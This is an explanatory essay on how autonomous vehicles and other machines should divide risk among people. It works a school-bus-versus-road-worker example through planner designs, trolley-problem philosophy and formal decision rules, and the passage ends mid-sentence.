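# How Autonomous Machines Should Allocate Harm: Driverless Cars, Scarce Resources and the Search for a Principled Rule

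## The choice between the bus and the road worker, and how a machine comes to face it

A driverless car is driven entirely by software, with no human ready to take over. Sometimes every path still open to the car puts somebody at risk, and whoever builds it needs a rule for choosing among them. The same problem arises wherever a machine divides danger or scarce help among people, such as when a formula ranks patients for donor organs. Engineers, philosophers, lawyers and psychologists disagree about where such a rule should come from.

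Suppose a driverless car with one passenger cannot stop in time. If it brakes in a straight line, it has a 0.9 probability of hitting a school bus carrying 20 children. If it swerves, it has a 0.5 probability of hitting a road worker. These numbers and the ones in the table are invented, and the unit is a person's chance of serious injury. The example leaves out the bus driver to keep the sums short.

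| | Car brakes in a straight line | Car swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a collision | 0.9, with the bus | 0.5, with the worker |
| Passenger | 0.10 if the car hits the bus | 0.02 overall |
| Each child, version 1 | 0.005 if the car hits the bus | 0 |
| Each child, version 2 | 0.03 if the car hits the bus | 0 |
| Road worker | 0 | 0.8 if the car hits the worker |

The passenger's 0.02 already covers both outcomes of the swerve, so it does not need to be multiplied further. The two versions differ only in how well the bus protects the children.

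Counting heads ignores how well each person is protected, so in both versions it would send the car into the one worker to spare the 20 children. In version 1, each child's chance of serious injury if the car brakes is 0.9 × 0.005, or 0.0045. The worker's chance if the car swerves is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4, which is nearly ninety times as high. The expected number of serious injuries among all 20 children is 0.09, less than a quarter of the worker's 0.4. In version 2, the children are less protected and their total rises to 0.54, more than the worker's figure, although each child still faces only about a fifteenth of the worker's risk. Multiplication cannot settle whether, in this version, many small chances of injury spread over 20 people should outweigh one large chance for a single person.

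Real school buses protect the people inside them. They are the safest vehicles on the road, according to *School Bus Safety*, a page from the NTSB, the US board that investigates transport accidents, and their seats have a steel inner structure that absorbs energy in a crash. Most of the people killed in crashes connected with school transport are outside the school vehicle. Such crashes killed 1,069 people from 2015 to 2024, according to *Traffic Safety Facts 2015-2024 Data* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency; 70% were in other vehicles, 15% were pedestrians and 11% were in the school vehicle. Of the 204 school-age children counted in NHTSA's *School-Transportation-Related Traffic Crashes*, 39 died inside a school vehicle and 77 on foot. These figures do not give a child's chance of injury in any one collision, so we cannot use them to judge whether version 1 or version 2 is nearer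 the truth.

### Harm and risk

Harm here means injury or death to a person, graded by severity; damage to property counts separately. Risk is the probability of harm multiplied by its severity. In the bus example, the harm is always a serious injury, so comparing risks only requires comparing probabilities.

Krügel (2024) notes in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, a Munich dissertation, that engineers working on driverless cars usually use "risk" to mean the probability of a collision, while decision theorists mean that probability weighted by severity. A car built only to minimize the probability of a collision would swerve even in version 1, where the worker bears nearly all the danger, because swerving lowers that probability from 0.9 to 0.5.

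The allocation of harm is how a decision distributes harm, or risk of harm, among the people it affects. A crash can harm one party much more than the other. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cyclist who collides with a car and is harmed far more than anyone inside it. Cyclists, pedestrians and road workers are called vulnerable road users because they have no vehicle body around them.

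### How a planner picks a path

Kapse (2026) describes five steps in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, a review of how engineers build these systems. In the first, sensing, cameras record colour and texture, lidar (ranging by laser) measures distance, and radar measures speed even in bad weather. Perception software turns the raw data into labelled objects, such as a bus, a person or the edge of a lane. Prediction software estimates where each of them will go next. The planning software, or planner, uses those estimates to compare possible paths and pick one. Control software then turns the chosen path into steering and braking, and the cycle repeats a fraction of a second later with new data.

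The bus example assumes that the machine can tell there are 20 children on board. Kapse points out that perception software typically passes on only a box and a label for each object. A planner that receives only the label "bus" has no way to count the children.

*A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) divides planning into the route to the destination, the behaviour (following, changing lane, giving way) and the trajectory, which is the exact path over the next few moments. The choice between the bus and the worker is a choice of trajectory. The planner scores each possible trajectory with a formula called a cost function and takes the one with the lowest score. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) gives a worked example, in which the planner joins short, ready-made movements into a branching network and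 a search algorithm finds the path with the lowest score. The score has four parts: the length of the path, its smoothness, its clearance from obstacles, and whether it enters areas that traffic rules forbid. None of the four, as named, distinguishes a bus from a road worker. The system considers people's interests in a separate check, which scores the reasons of everyone involved at each time step and can trigger a new plan.

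Other designs include people in the formula itself. A Google patent, *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle* (Teller and Lombrozo, 2014), describes a car waiting behind a truck that blocks its view of a traffic light. Moving into the next lane would improve the view but carries several risks. The software multiplies the severity score of each risk by its probability, then adds the results to get the total risk of the move. Hitting a pedestrian scores 100,000, a collision with an oncoming vehicle 20,000, a collision with the truck 5,000, and missing a planned right turn 50. If the car has no turn to make, the total risk is 8. The better view is worth 30, so the car moves over. If it does have a turn to make, the total risk is 58 and the car stays where it is.

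The ratio between two such scores is an exchange rate, the amount of one good a decision-maker gives up for a unit of another. On these figures, a 1-in-2,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian counts exactly as much as a missed turn. Many people would object to that, and they can because the number is explicit. Teller and Lombrozo offer the scores as illustrations, and a patent is not evidence that any car on the road uses them. Their only argument for the 100,000 is that hitting a pedestrian is very undesirable and worse than hitting another vehicle, which supports the ranking but doesn't establish how much worse it is.

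Less of this is visible in systems that learn to drive. In an end-to-end design, one neural network goes straight from sensor data to steering, which makes it hard for engineers to trace a bad decision to its cause. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, combines a learned model with separate software checks. The model predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car, and it trains in simulation, where its actions earn rewards or penalties, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). Separate software in the car then checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, as Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains. The rewards and penalties serve much the same purpose as a cost function, but they are applied earlier, during training. Waymo does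 not give their sizes in either account, or explain how the car ranks two paths that both risk a collision.

### A score set in advance, for every car

So if anyone chooses between the bus and the worker, they do so long before the car encounters either. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, places the moral question at this earlier stage. Roff argues that it would be absurd to say the car has a duty not to kill, but reasonable to question the engineers who chose its objectives.

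Roff also criticises discussing driverless cars through the trolley problem, the philosophers' puzzle about diverting a runaway tram from five people towards one. The puzzle involves a single choice with known results, whereas a car makes a long series of choices on incomplete information, each of which affects what it can do next. The bus example partly meets this objection because its outcomes are uncertain, but it still covers only one moment. The car's speed as it came upon the bus, and the gap it had left in front, resulted from choices the same planner made a few seconds earlier.

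Those earlier choices also shift risk from some people to others. A car that gives cyclists more room drives closer to oncoming traffic. *Controlling vehicle lateral lane positioning*, another Google patent, describes software that sets a sideways gap for each nearby object, with larger gaps for large trucks, cyclists and pedestrians, and weights each gap when calculating the final path. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, argue that driverless cars distribute risk in this way in regular traffic, explicitly or implicitly, and that a simple rule such as "hitting the brakes" does not avoid it. In the bus example, braking in a straight line is one of the two allocations.

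Tolksdorf and colleagues measured how much risk a planner can shift between a car and other road users. They ran 683 simulated traffic scenes with a planner that minimised only the car's own risk, and again with one that gave equal weight to the car's risk and everyone else's. Equal weighting raised the car's own risk by 7 to 9% and cut the risk to each of the other road users by 8 to 22%, depending on how well the others could predict the car. A third setting, which ignored the car's own risk, produced the highest combined risk. The other vehicles in these simulations did not react to the car, so the percentages may not carry over to real streets, though somebody would still have to choose the weights there.

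Small changes in risk matter when a large fleet repeats them. Suppose a lane position adds a one in ten million chance of hitting a cyclist each time a car passes one. No passenger would notice the difference, but over a hundred million passes that one setting would cause about ten more collisions. Waymo's cars alone have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver.

### Why leave it to a machine

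*Why should we ever automate moral decision making?* (Conitzer, 2024) collects the reasons why machines end up making decisions of this kind, despite the objection that they should not make them at all. For cars the obvious reason is speed, because a passenger who has not been watching the road cannot usefully take over in the last second. Another is scale, since nobody can review millions of small decisions one at a time. A third is consistency. People decide badly when they are tired or have a stake in the result, and some take bribes, whereas a policy fixed in advance treats similar cases the same way. Auditors can also test such a policy on as many inputs as they like.

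Conitzer does not claim that these reasons outweigh the dangers, and the dangers differ from one reason to the next. If a machine is used for scale, people can check a sample of its past decisions and correct the policy before much goes wrong. But no human sees a decision in time when the machine is used for speed, and nothing inherent limits how bad that decision can be. The choice between the bus and the worker has to be made at that speed, so any human judgment must be built into the rule beforehand.

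### Where a rule could come from

Designers could arrive at the rule in three ways. They could ask managers, experts or the public for their intuitions about what the car should do, and build in the answer. They could train the machine to reproduce what human drivers do. Or they could start with an explicit theory that states how to trade lives, safety and resources against one another, and derive the choice from that.

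Each approach has a weakness. Asking people shows what they think, which, as Roff says, may differ from what morality requires. Imitation needs examples, but Kapse considers it nearly impossible to cover every driving situation in training, and a choice between hitting a bus and hitting a road worker is extremely rare. For theory, Conitzer observes that ethics has no mathematical framework as widely accepted as probability theory, and that crude moral arithmetic would have a doctor kill one patient to give the organs to others. Engineers can calculate the risks, but Krügel argues that whether a risk is acceptable is a value judgment, which does not come from vehicle technology.

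In practice, designers mix the sources. Teller and Lombrozo's patent multiplies probability by severity, a formula from decision theory, but its scores seem to come from somebody's intuition. The lane-position patent takes its gaps from human driving and then adds weights.

Several kinds of evidence bear on this choice. Moral argument and mathematics should show which rules are consistent and what they would have the car do in both versions of the example, though any proof depends on premises it does not establish. The law determines what a manufacturer may build, regardless of what the public prefers. Surveys and experiments record stated preferences, meaning what people say should be done, and need to be checked for whether the answers stay the same when the wording or the probabilities change. Researchers have also fitted rules to the judgments of managers, doctors or voters, which can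 help show whether those people apply a roughly constant exchange rate. Crash records and data from cars in service can show what drivers do in an emergency and how often a choice like this one arises at all, which is disputed. Hospitals and organ registries already allocate by formula, so their experience can show what happens once a rule is public and people live under it. Tests of language models, the systems behind chatbots, can show what exchange rates a machine acquires when nobody has deliberately set any.

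## Moral arguments about who may be harmed

Much of the philosophical writing about harming some people to spare others goes back to a case in Foot (1967), *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. A tram is out of control, and all its driver can do is choose between two tracks. The first has five workmen on it and the second has a single workman, and the tram will kill whoever is on the track it takes. Foot took it as obvious that the driver should steer towards the one man. Yet most people would be appalled if a judge had an innocent man executed to stop rioters from killing five hostages. Both choices sacrifice one person to save five, so the number of deaths cannot explain why people react so differently.

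Foot explains this by distinguishing negative duties, which are duties not to injure people, from positive duties, which are duties to help them. Negative duties are usually stricter. The judge would break a negative duty to carry out a positive one. The tram driver will injure somebody on either track, so the choice is only between negative duties, and Foot concludes that the driver should do the least injury possible. Philosophers often discuss the same contrast as doing and allowing harm, or killing and letting die.

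The driverless car in the bus example seems to be in the tram driver's position. Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, quotes a case from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson in which a car's brakes fail and the driver can carry on into five people, steer right into one, or steer left and die. On Thomson's view, a driver who lets go of the wheel kills the five and cannot plausibly claim to have let them die. If that is right, a car that brakes into the bus injures the children rather than merely failing to help them.

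Foot's conclusion favours braking in version 1, where the bus protects the children well. In version 2, "least injury" could mean the lower total, which favours swerving, or not exposing any one person to a large risk, which favours braking. The tram case doesn't settle which meaning is right, because everyone in it faces certain death.

### The bystander and the footbridge

Thomson named the trolley problem in a 1976 article. In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) replaced the driver with a passer-by standing at a switch. If the passer-by does nothing, five people die, but the passer-by has not killed them. On Foot's account, the passer-by, like the judge, seems to be choosing between killing one person and failing to help five, and so should not throw the switch. Thomson thought the passer-by was morally permitted to turn the trolley, but everyone she asked said it would be wrong to stop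 a trolley by pushing a fat man off a footbridge into its path.

Her solution depends on how the rescuer saves the five. We may take something that already threatens many people and make it threaten fewer, provided that our means do not themselves violate an important right of those few. Turning a trolley does not wrong the man on the other track if he escapes, but pushing someone off a bridge wrongs them even if they land unhurt.

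In version 2 the swerve passes this test, if expected injuries are the right thing to count. The car already threatens the bus, and steering is not in itself a wrong to the worker. But a planner that only adds up harm might also find paths that fail the test, such as shunting an occupied car into the gap to shield the bus. Kamm argues that even a driver who would otherwise kill five may not topple a man onto the track, or set off a bomb that stops the trolley and kills somebody nearby. A cost function based only on probabilities and severities cannot distinguish such acts from steering away.

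Thomson also asked whether track workers accept the danger when they take the job. She doubted it, since nobody asks them to agree to be run down by a trolley to save five others, and she thought turning the trolley would be just as permissible if all six people were young children. A promise may matter more. In a case she carried over from 1976, a mayor has put picnic tables on a disused track and guaranteed that no trolley will ever enter it. Thomson held that the mayor may not turn a trolley onto a hospital patient having lunch there, and was surprised that some people disagreed. A road worker in a lane that the authorities have closed has a similar guarantee, but it comes from the road authority, and the patient's right in Thomson's case was against the mayor who had made the promise.

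In 2008 Thomson withdrew her earlier view that a bystander may turn the trolley onto one person to save five. Shaver (2011), in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, sets out her argument. Suppose the bystander could also turn the trolley onto himself. He would not be morally required to do so, but if he declined, he would not be permitted to turn it onto someone else and would have to let the five die. In the ordinary case he cannot turn it onto himself, but most bystanders would have declined to do so, so they still cannot decently regard themselves as entitled to sacrifice another person. A bystander who would have sacrificed himself still lacks the other person's consent.

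Shaver objects that an act can be right even if the person doing it is in no position to feel entitled to do it. Someone too selfish to put up with a blackened toenail to save five lives should still blacken a stranger's toenail if that is what it takes. In a case closer to the trolley problem, Kamm thinks you may shield the five, knowing that the trolley will bounce off the shield towards someone else, even if you would not have done so had it been going to bounce towards you.

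This dispute matters less for driverless cars than it might seem, because Thomson never extended her withdrawal to drivers. According to Kamm, Thomson still held that the driver must steer towards the one, and that a driver who could save the five by sacrificing only himself has a duty to do so. Someone might reply that the engineers are more like bystanders, since they are not in the car when it meets the bus. In a similar case of Kamm's, a driver is thrown clear of the trolley and lands beside a switch. If he does nothing, he would now only be letting the five die, but he would still become their killer because he started the trolley. Kamm thinks he may turn the trolley, and a company that puts a car on the road has set a threat moving in much the same way.

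These arguments also fall short of a rule for software when they show only that an act is permissible. Thomson thought in 1985 that turning the trolley wrongs the one man but is permissible, and that people who feel it is optional are right. A person can choose whether to act on that permission, but the planner will do one thing or the other every time, so its designers need to know whether it should swerve as well as whether it may.

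### Double effect without intentions

Foot was arguing against the doctrine of double effect, which Catholic writers use in discussing abortion. According to the doctrine, a person may sometimes cause a harm they foresee but do not intend, even where it would be wrong to aim at that harm as an end or a means. The doctrine distinguishes the driver, who only foresees a death, from the judge, who needs the innocent man to die. Foot points out that if the man on the track found a foothold in the tunnel wall and survived, the driver would not climb down and kill him with a crowbar.

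She rejected the doctrine because of cases like this one. A hospital could save five patients by making a certain gas, but this would release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient whom the staff cannot move. Making the gas seems wrong even though nobody intends the sixth patient's death.

A planner only compares scores and does not intend anything in the ordinary sense. So perhaps the doctrine should apply to the designers, who foresee that a car will someday hit a worker but whose plans do not depend on it. But it isn't clear that their intentions matter either. Kamm describes a driver who turns the trolley away from the five only because the man on the other track is his enemy, and she thinks he may still turn it. If she is right, the software's lack of intentions does not affect whether the swerve is permissible.

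The alternative is to examine the plan itself. Thomson considered a test on which a rescuer uses a person only if the rescue would have failed if that person had not been there. Engineers could run this test in simulation by deleting the worker from the scene and checking whether the chosen path still avoids the bus. The path still avoids it, so the swerve does not use the worker. In the footbridge case, by contrast, the rescue fails if the man is deleted.

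Thomson did not think the test was good enough. In one variant, the side track loops back towards the five, and only the one man's body stops the trolley from reaching them. Thomson still thought turning the trolley was permissible, even though the rescue now depends on him. A planner that rejected every path failing the test would therefore reject some that she allows. If it accepted every path that passes, it would accept the equivalent of Foot's gas case.

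### Whether the numbers count

Foot also thought that a doctor with a scarce drug should save five patients who each need a fifth of it rather than one who needs it all. In *Who is Wronged?*, a short reply to Foot, Anscombe (1967) asked who could complain if the doctor saved the one. The doctor did not owe the drug to any of the five in particular, and it did not go to waste. Anscombe concluded that nobody is wronged, and that the larger number is a good reason to save the five but does not oblige the doctor to do so.

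In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) went further and argued that a difference in numbers is irrelevant in itself. When he could not save everyone, he was inclined to toss a coin to give each person an equal chance of survival, which seemed to him to best express equal concern. Bradley (2009) explains in *Saving People and Flipping Coins* that if the choice is between saving A and B or saving C, each of the three has a 50 percent chance. The odds would be the same with one person on one side and ten billion on the other, a case that Sanders discusses.

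Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate ethics*, reconstructs part of Taurek's case from a choice between saving one stranger's life and saving another stranger's arm. On this argument, the owner of the arm could permissibly save it if the choice were his, and what we ought to do must be the same as what he ought to do, so it cannot be true that we ought to save the life. Parfit asks whether we differ from the owner of the arm. One obvious possible difference is that people have some licence to favour their own bodies, which a carmaker choosing in advance among strangers lacks. Parfit also argues that equal concern, to which Taurek appeals, favours saving more people. If each person's survival has the same weight, then the survival of more people has more weight, and a coin toss disregards the claims of the additional people.

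Lawlor, in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, denies that we have to choose between these views and holds that numbers matter but do not always decide the question. In a 2009 article, Ben Saunders defended another compromise, a weighted lottery that gives each group a chance of rescue in proportion to its size. A group of five would have a five-in-six chance against one person.

The table applies both lotteries to the bus example, leaving out the passenger. The weighted lottery has 21 tickets, 20 for swerving and one for braking.

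| | Each child, version 1 | Each child, version 2 | Road worker | Expected injuries, version 1 | Expected injuries, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always brake | 0.0045 | 0.027 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Always swerve | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Even coin | 0.002 | 0.0135 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Weighted lottery | 0.0002 | 0.001 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

An even coin toss does not produce the equality that Taurek wanted. In his example everyone who loses the toss dies, so an even toss gives everyone the same chance of survival. Here the losers may well escape unhurt, and the coin leaves the worker at far greater risk than any child. To give all 21 people the same chance of injury, the car would have to brake about 94% of the time in version 2 and 99% in version 1. The weighted lottery does badly in version 1, where it nearly always sends the car towards the worker, because its tickets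 depend only on the number of people on each side.

Anscombe's argument is also hard to apply to cars. Her patients had no claim to the drug, but the children and the worker each have a claim not to be hit, so whoever the car hits has grounds for complaint. Thomson noted that Taurek was writing about whom to save, which is a different question from whom we may harm.

### Agreeing to the rule in advance

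Counting can also be defended by appeal to what people would accept before they know where they will be standing. An ex ante judgment is based on people's chances before the event, and an ex post judgment on what happened to them. Ex post, an injured worker has lost a great deal and gained nothing. Ex ante, a person who is equally likely to be any of the 21 people in version 2 has a chance of serious injury of about 0.026 if cars brake and 0.019 if they swerve, so swerving is the better rule for everybody. In version 1 the figures are 0.004 and 0.019, so everybody would choose braking. On this argument, nobody has to accept a worse prospect for the sake of others.

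Berkey argues in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* that cars that minimise total harm will tend to spread the risk evenly, because people generally cannot predict their position in a future conflict on the road. Berkey admits exceptions but expects them to be unusual. One example is someone who regularly drives a certain road only in the direction where minimising harm usually means hitting that person.

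Road workers are a more serious exception, because they stand in the road every working day. With the version 2 figures, the agreement breaks down once a person would be the worker in about 6% of these encounters and a child on the bus in the rest, because the swerving rule then no longer lowers that person's risk. An office worker who sometimes crosses the road on foot might be below that threshold, but someone who repairs roads for a living will be far above it.

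A defender of the rule could answer that road workers also ride in vehicles and have children who take the bus, so they gain from harm-reducing cars elsewhere. That may be true, but the defender cannot assume that these gains make up for the loss, because that depends on how often each kind of encounter happens. Higher pay for the job might also help, but this reply would appeal to consent, so it would have to answer Thomson's doubt about what the track workers had really agreed to.

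### Who created the risk

Kauppinen argues in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* that who may be harmed depends partly on who created the danger. The arguments so far have involved only people who did nothing to create it. In Kauppinen's example, three friends racing home from a party jump over a wall and land in front of a truck. The driver can hit them or steer onto the footpath, where one man is walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks it would be wrong to steer at the man, because the three friends created the danger. But if the three were marathon runners sent the wrong way by a misleading sign, they could not have known, and Kauppinen thinks the driver should steer towards the one man.

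On this view, people are liable to bear the harm if they acted voluntarily, could have known that they might force such a choice on someone, and had a reasonable alternative. They can be liable without being to blame. Even a careful person who goes for a drive is slightly liable, and Kauppinen extends this to the user of a driverless car. Suppose the car goes out of control and can only hit a sunbather in a park or plunge into a ravine. The programmer, who has no special duty to either person, should direct most of the risk at the user. Because the user's responsibility is small, Kauppinen suggests a lottery that no human driver could carry out, in which the car risks the user's life with a probability of perhaps 4/5 and the sunbather's with 1/5.

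Responsibility for the danger counts in favour of braking in the bus example. The passenger chose to travel by car, and swerving instead of braking would reduce the passenger's chance of serious injury from 0.09 to 0.02 while moving risk to the worker. But responsibility gives no reason to favour either the worker or the children, since none of them created the danger.

Berkey thinks vehicle occupants should generally bear more of the risk than pedestrians, because occupants expose others to serious danger for their own benefit. It may therefore be wrong for a car to swerve into one pedestrian, even to protect several occupants. In the bus case, this would give the worker a stronger claim to protection than the children, although it seems odd to hold schoolchildren to a choice that adults made for them.

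Berkey starts from equal shares of risk between vehicles and allows departures that reduce total harm. The worry is about the period of hybrid traffic, when driverless cars share the road with human-driven ones and are used mostly by wealthier people. In one example, a bus with a human driver has strayed into a driverless car's lane on a cliff road. If the car keeps going, the bus has about a 90% chance of going over the edge with 31 people on board. If the car steers into the cliff wall, its single occupant has about a 10% chance of dying. A car built always to protect its occupants would keep going. Such cars would shift risk onto people who cannot afford them. Berkey would still prefer them to no driverless cars at all if they made everyone safer, but doubts that these are the only options. Cheap driverless taxis would weaken the worry about wealth.

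Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin object to holding users responsible in this way, arguing that a person whose driverless car crashes did nothing that other users don't do and was simply unlucky. Kauppinen replies that an unlucky user may be liable without being to blame. The objection still has some force, because if all users create the risk equally, it would be fairer for all of them to share the harm. Insurance can spread the financial losses among them, but not the physical injuries.

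Fault is also hard to determine. On camera, the reckless friends and the lost runners would both look like three people coming over a barrier. A worker outside the cones might be careless or might be pulling a colleague out of danger. Telling such people apart requires working out what they knew and intended, which Kauppinen thinks present and near-future cars cannot do. He considers a compromise in which humans drive where collisions with people are likely, though this would probably cause more accidents overall. The passenger is an easier case, because the designers know from the start that someone in the car has chosen to travel in it.

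### Whether to trust the examples

Most of these arguments appeal at some point to people's reactions to invented cases. Königs (2022), in *Of trolleys and self-driving cars*, argues that the trolley problem is a reason to distrust those reactions. After more than forty years, philosophers have not found a principle that fits the whole pattern of responses and also seems morally important. Some responses suggest no such principle exists. Joshua Greene found that people typically condemn pushing the man off the footbridge, but a majority accept dropping him onto the track through a trapdoor worked by a switch. It is hard to believe that the trapdoor makes a moral difference.

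Königs infers that our reactions depend on arbitrary details, and that our reactions to driverless car crashes probably do too, because the cases are so similar. On this view, designers should instead reason from more general judgments, for instance that killing fewer people is better than killing more, or that people in cars must not shift risk onto cyclists and pedestrians.

One reply is that trolley cases mislead us because they are simplified, and that realistic cases would produce sounder reactions. Königs answers that nobody has shown this, and that adding probabilities is unlikely to help because people reason badly about them. Another reply is that general principles only summarise our reactions to cases, so they have the same faults. Königs responds that trolley-like cases would be a tiny share of what such principles summarise. Norbert Paulo, by Königs's account, thinks that reactions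 to trolley cases can be used to check theories even while the problem is unsolved. Kamm defends the artificiality of the cases on the grounds that philosophers construct them, like scientific experiments, so that rival theories imply different answers.

The general judgments that Königs recommends conflict in version 2, where reducing the number of injuries favours swerving and keeping risk away from pedestrians favours braking. It is difficult to see how to decide which matters more without a judgment about this case or others like it. Königs's evidence is also strongest for the footbridge and its variants, where a trapdoor is enough to change people's minds. The judgment that a driver about to hit five people may steer towards one seems much more stable. Foot, Thomson and Kamm all accept it, and Thomson was prepared to give up her 2008 argument about bystanders if that argument implied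 otherwise.

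## Decision rules for cars, written as mathematics

In version 2 of the bus example, reducing the number of injuries conflicts with keeping risk away from pedestrians, and anyone who writes a cost function has to settle that conflict. Philosophers and engineers have proposed several formulas, most of which start with each person's risk on each path and differ in how they combine the risks of different people.

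The simplest formula adds up each person's expected harm, and the planner takes the path with the lowest total. The table gives the figures for all 22 people in the example, including the passenger.

| | Braking, version 1 | Braking, version 2 | Swerving, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| All 20 children together | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Road worker | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
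| Total risk | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Highest risk to any one person | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.40 |

To minimize total risk, the car should brake in version 1 and swerve in version 2. The answer changes once a child's chance of serious injury, if the car hits the bus, passes about 0.018. It also depends on the number of children on board. With the version 2 figures, the car should brake if the bus carries 12 children and swerve if it carries 13. A car is unlikely to know the injury risk or the number of children that precisely.

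If the estimates are right on average, no other rule leads to fewer injuries over many such encounters, which is a strong argument for this one. But in version 2, following it raises the worker's chance of serious injury from zero to 0.40 to spare each child a chance of 0.027.

### Protecting the worst-off person

The philosopher Derek Leben proposed a different rule in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). It is based on the work of John Rawls, who asked what principles people would agree on if they did not know which position in society they would occupy. Rawls thought they would use maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst-off person fares best. Leben's algorithm takes the car's estimate of each person's chance of survival under each action and chooses the action for which the lowest of these chances is highest.

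When the harm is serious injury instead of death, the worst-off person is the passenger if the car brakes (0.09) and the worker if it swerves (0.40). Under maximin, the car therefore brakes in both versions, regardless of the number of children.

Geoff Keeling objects in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) that maximin gives too much weight to the claims of the worst-off. Suppose braking instead gave each of the 20 children a 0.39 chance of serious injury. Nearly eight of them would be seriously injured on average, yet maximin would still have the car brake, because the worker's 0.40 is higher than any child's 0.39.

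The derivation from Rawls is also open to doubt. Rawls thought maximin was reasonable in special conditions: people cannot estimate the probabilities, they care little about gaining more than the guaranteed minimum, and the other options could have intolerable outcomes. A serious injury may well be intolerable, but Leben's algorithm starts from estimated probabilities, and the ex ante argument implies that people who knew them would choose swerving in version 2. Leben's use of maximin is easier to defend if the car's probabilities are little more than guesses, but the algorithm relies on those same probabilities.

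### Ranking people's claims on the car

Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, propose an "ethical valence theory" that does not add up risks across people. Every road user has a claim on the car not to be harmed, which is stronger the worse the injury would be. Each person also has a valence, a rank that reflects how far the public would want the car to protect someone of that kind. The car then uses a "moral profile" to balance its passengers against everyone outside it. The theory applies only when every available action would endanger someone or break a traffic rule; otherwise the car plans as usual.

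A car with the "risk-averse altruism" profile protects the road user with the highest valence as long as the risk to its own passengers is not severe. A car with the "threshold egoism" profile protects its passengers as long as the risk to anyone with a higher valence is not severe. A risk usually counts as severe if the change of speed in the crash brings a 10% chance of serious injury. For a head-on crash between vehicles, the limit is a change of 7.78 metres per second, or 28 km/h.

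Evans and colleagues simulate a car that can hit an oncoming vehicle, a young pedestrian or a wall. At 15 metres per second, the altruist car runs over the pedestrian and the egoist car hits the wall. At half that speed, the altruist car hits the wall and the egoist car runs over the pedestrian. The names are misleading at the higher speed because each profile has an exception. The altruist car stops protecting the pedestrian because both the wall and the oncoming vehicle would put its passengers at severe risk. The egoist car stops protecting its passengers because hitting the pedestrian, who ranks above them, would cause severe harm.

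The sample ranking places children in vehicles above adult pedestrians, and adult pedestrians above adults in vehicles. In the bus example, with an adult passenger, this ranking makes the altruist car swerve in both versions, because the children rank highest and the passenger's risk is small. In version 1, swerving would expose the worker to a 0.4 chance of serious injury to spare each child a 0.0045 chance. The egoist car would brake in both versions, because swerving would put the worker at severe risk and braking would not do the same to the children.

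The version 1 result is hard to defend. Under the theory, claims are supposed to count in proportion to their strength, but in these profiles a person's rank comes before the size of their risk, except at the severity limit. Dropping age from the ranking would help. Evans and colleagues note that a German ethics commission rules out distinctions by age, and suggest that vulnerability might be an acceptable basis. The worker would then rank highest and the altruist car would brake, though the passenger's 0.10 chance of injury in a collision with the bus is exactly at the 10% limit.

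Evans and colleagues offer a structure that designers and the public can fill with their own rankings, and they don't claim that either profile is correct. They also discuss an example from the engineer Noah Goodall that is a problem for most harm-based rules. If a car hits a motorcyclist who is wearing a helmet rather than one who isn't, because the first will be hurt less, riders have a reason not to wear helmets.

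### The Munich planner

A group at the Technical University of Munich has gone further towards working software. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in February 2023, describes a planner that scores risk to everyone around the car in ordinary driving as well as in emergencies. Geisslinger's doctoral dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), develops the same design.

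Ten times a second, the planner generates a set of possible paths covering the next two seconds. A neural network predicts where other road users will go and how uncertain each prediction is, which gives a probability of collision for every path. The planner multiplies this probability by the harm the collision would do. Each person's risk on a path is the highest value of this product over the two seconds.

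The harm estimate depends mainly on how abruptly a crash changes a person's speed. For road user 1 in a collision with road user 2, the change is

Δv₁ = m₂ / (m₁ + m₂) × √(v₁² + v₂² − 2v₁v₂ cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions of travel. Suppose a car of 1,500 kg travelling at 15 metres per second hits a stationary bus of 12,000 kg. The car's speed changes by 13.3 metres per second and the bus's by only 1.7. If the car hits a person of 75 kg instead, the person's speed changes by 14.3 and the car's by 0.7. A further formula converts the change of speed into harm:

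H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c₂))

H is the probability of a serious injury, meaning level 3 or higher on a standard medical scale. The constant c₂ depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. Geisslinger and colleagues estimated the constants from a US government crash database, separately for people with and without a vehicle around them. They left out age and sex. Crashes on the driver's side looked worse in the raw data only because the driver's seat is occupied more often, so they treated the two sides as equal.

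The planner then applies a limit called the maximum acceptable risk. Paths that exceed it are invalid, and the car may take one only if it has no valid path. In one of Geisslinger's simulations, a car without a limit overtakes a slow scooter on a country road despite heavy oncoming traffic. With a limit of one in ten million, it stays behind the scooter.

Among valid paths, the planner balances risk against progress and comfort. If none is valid, it considers only risk. The car in the bus example would be in that position under any plausible limit, since both of its options carry enormous risks by the standards of normal driving. The choice then depends on this formula:

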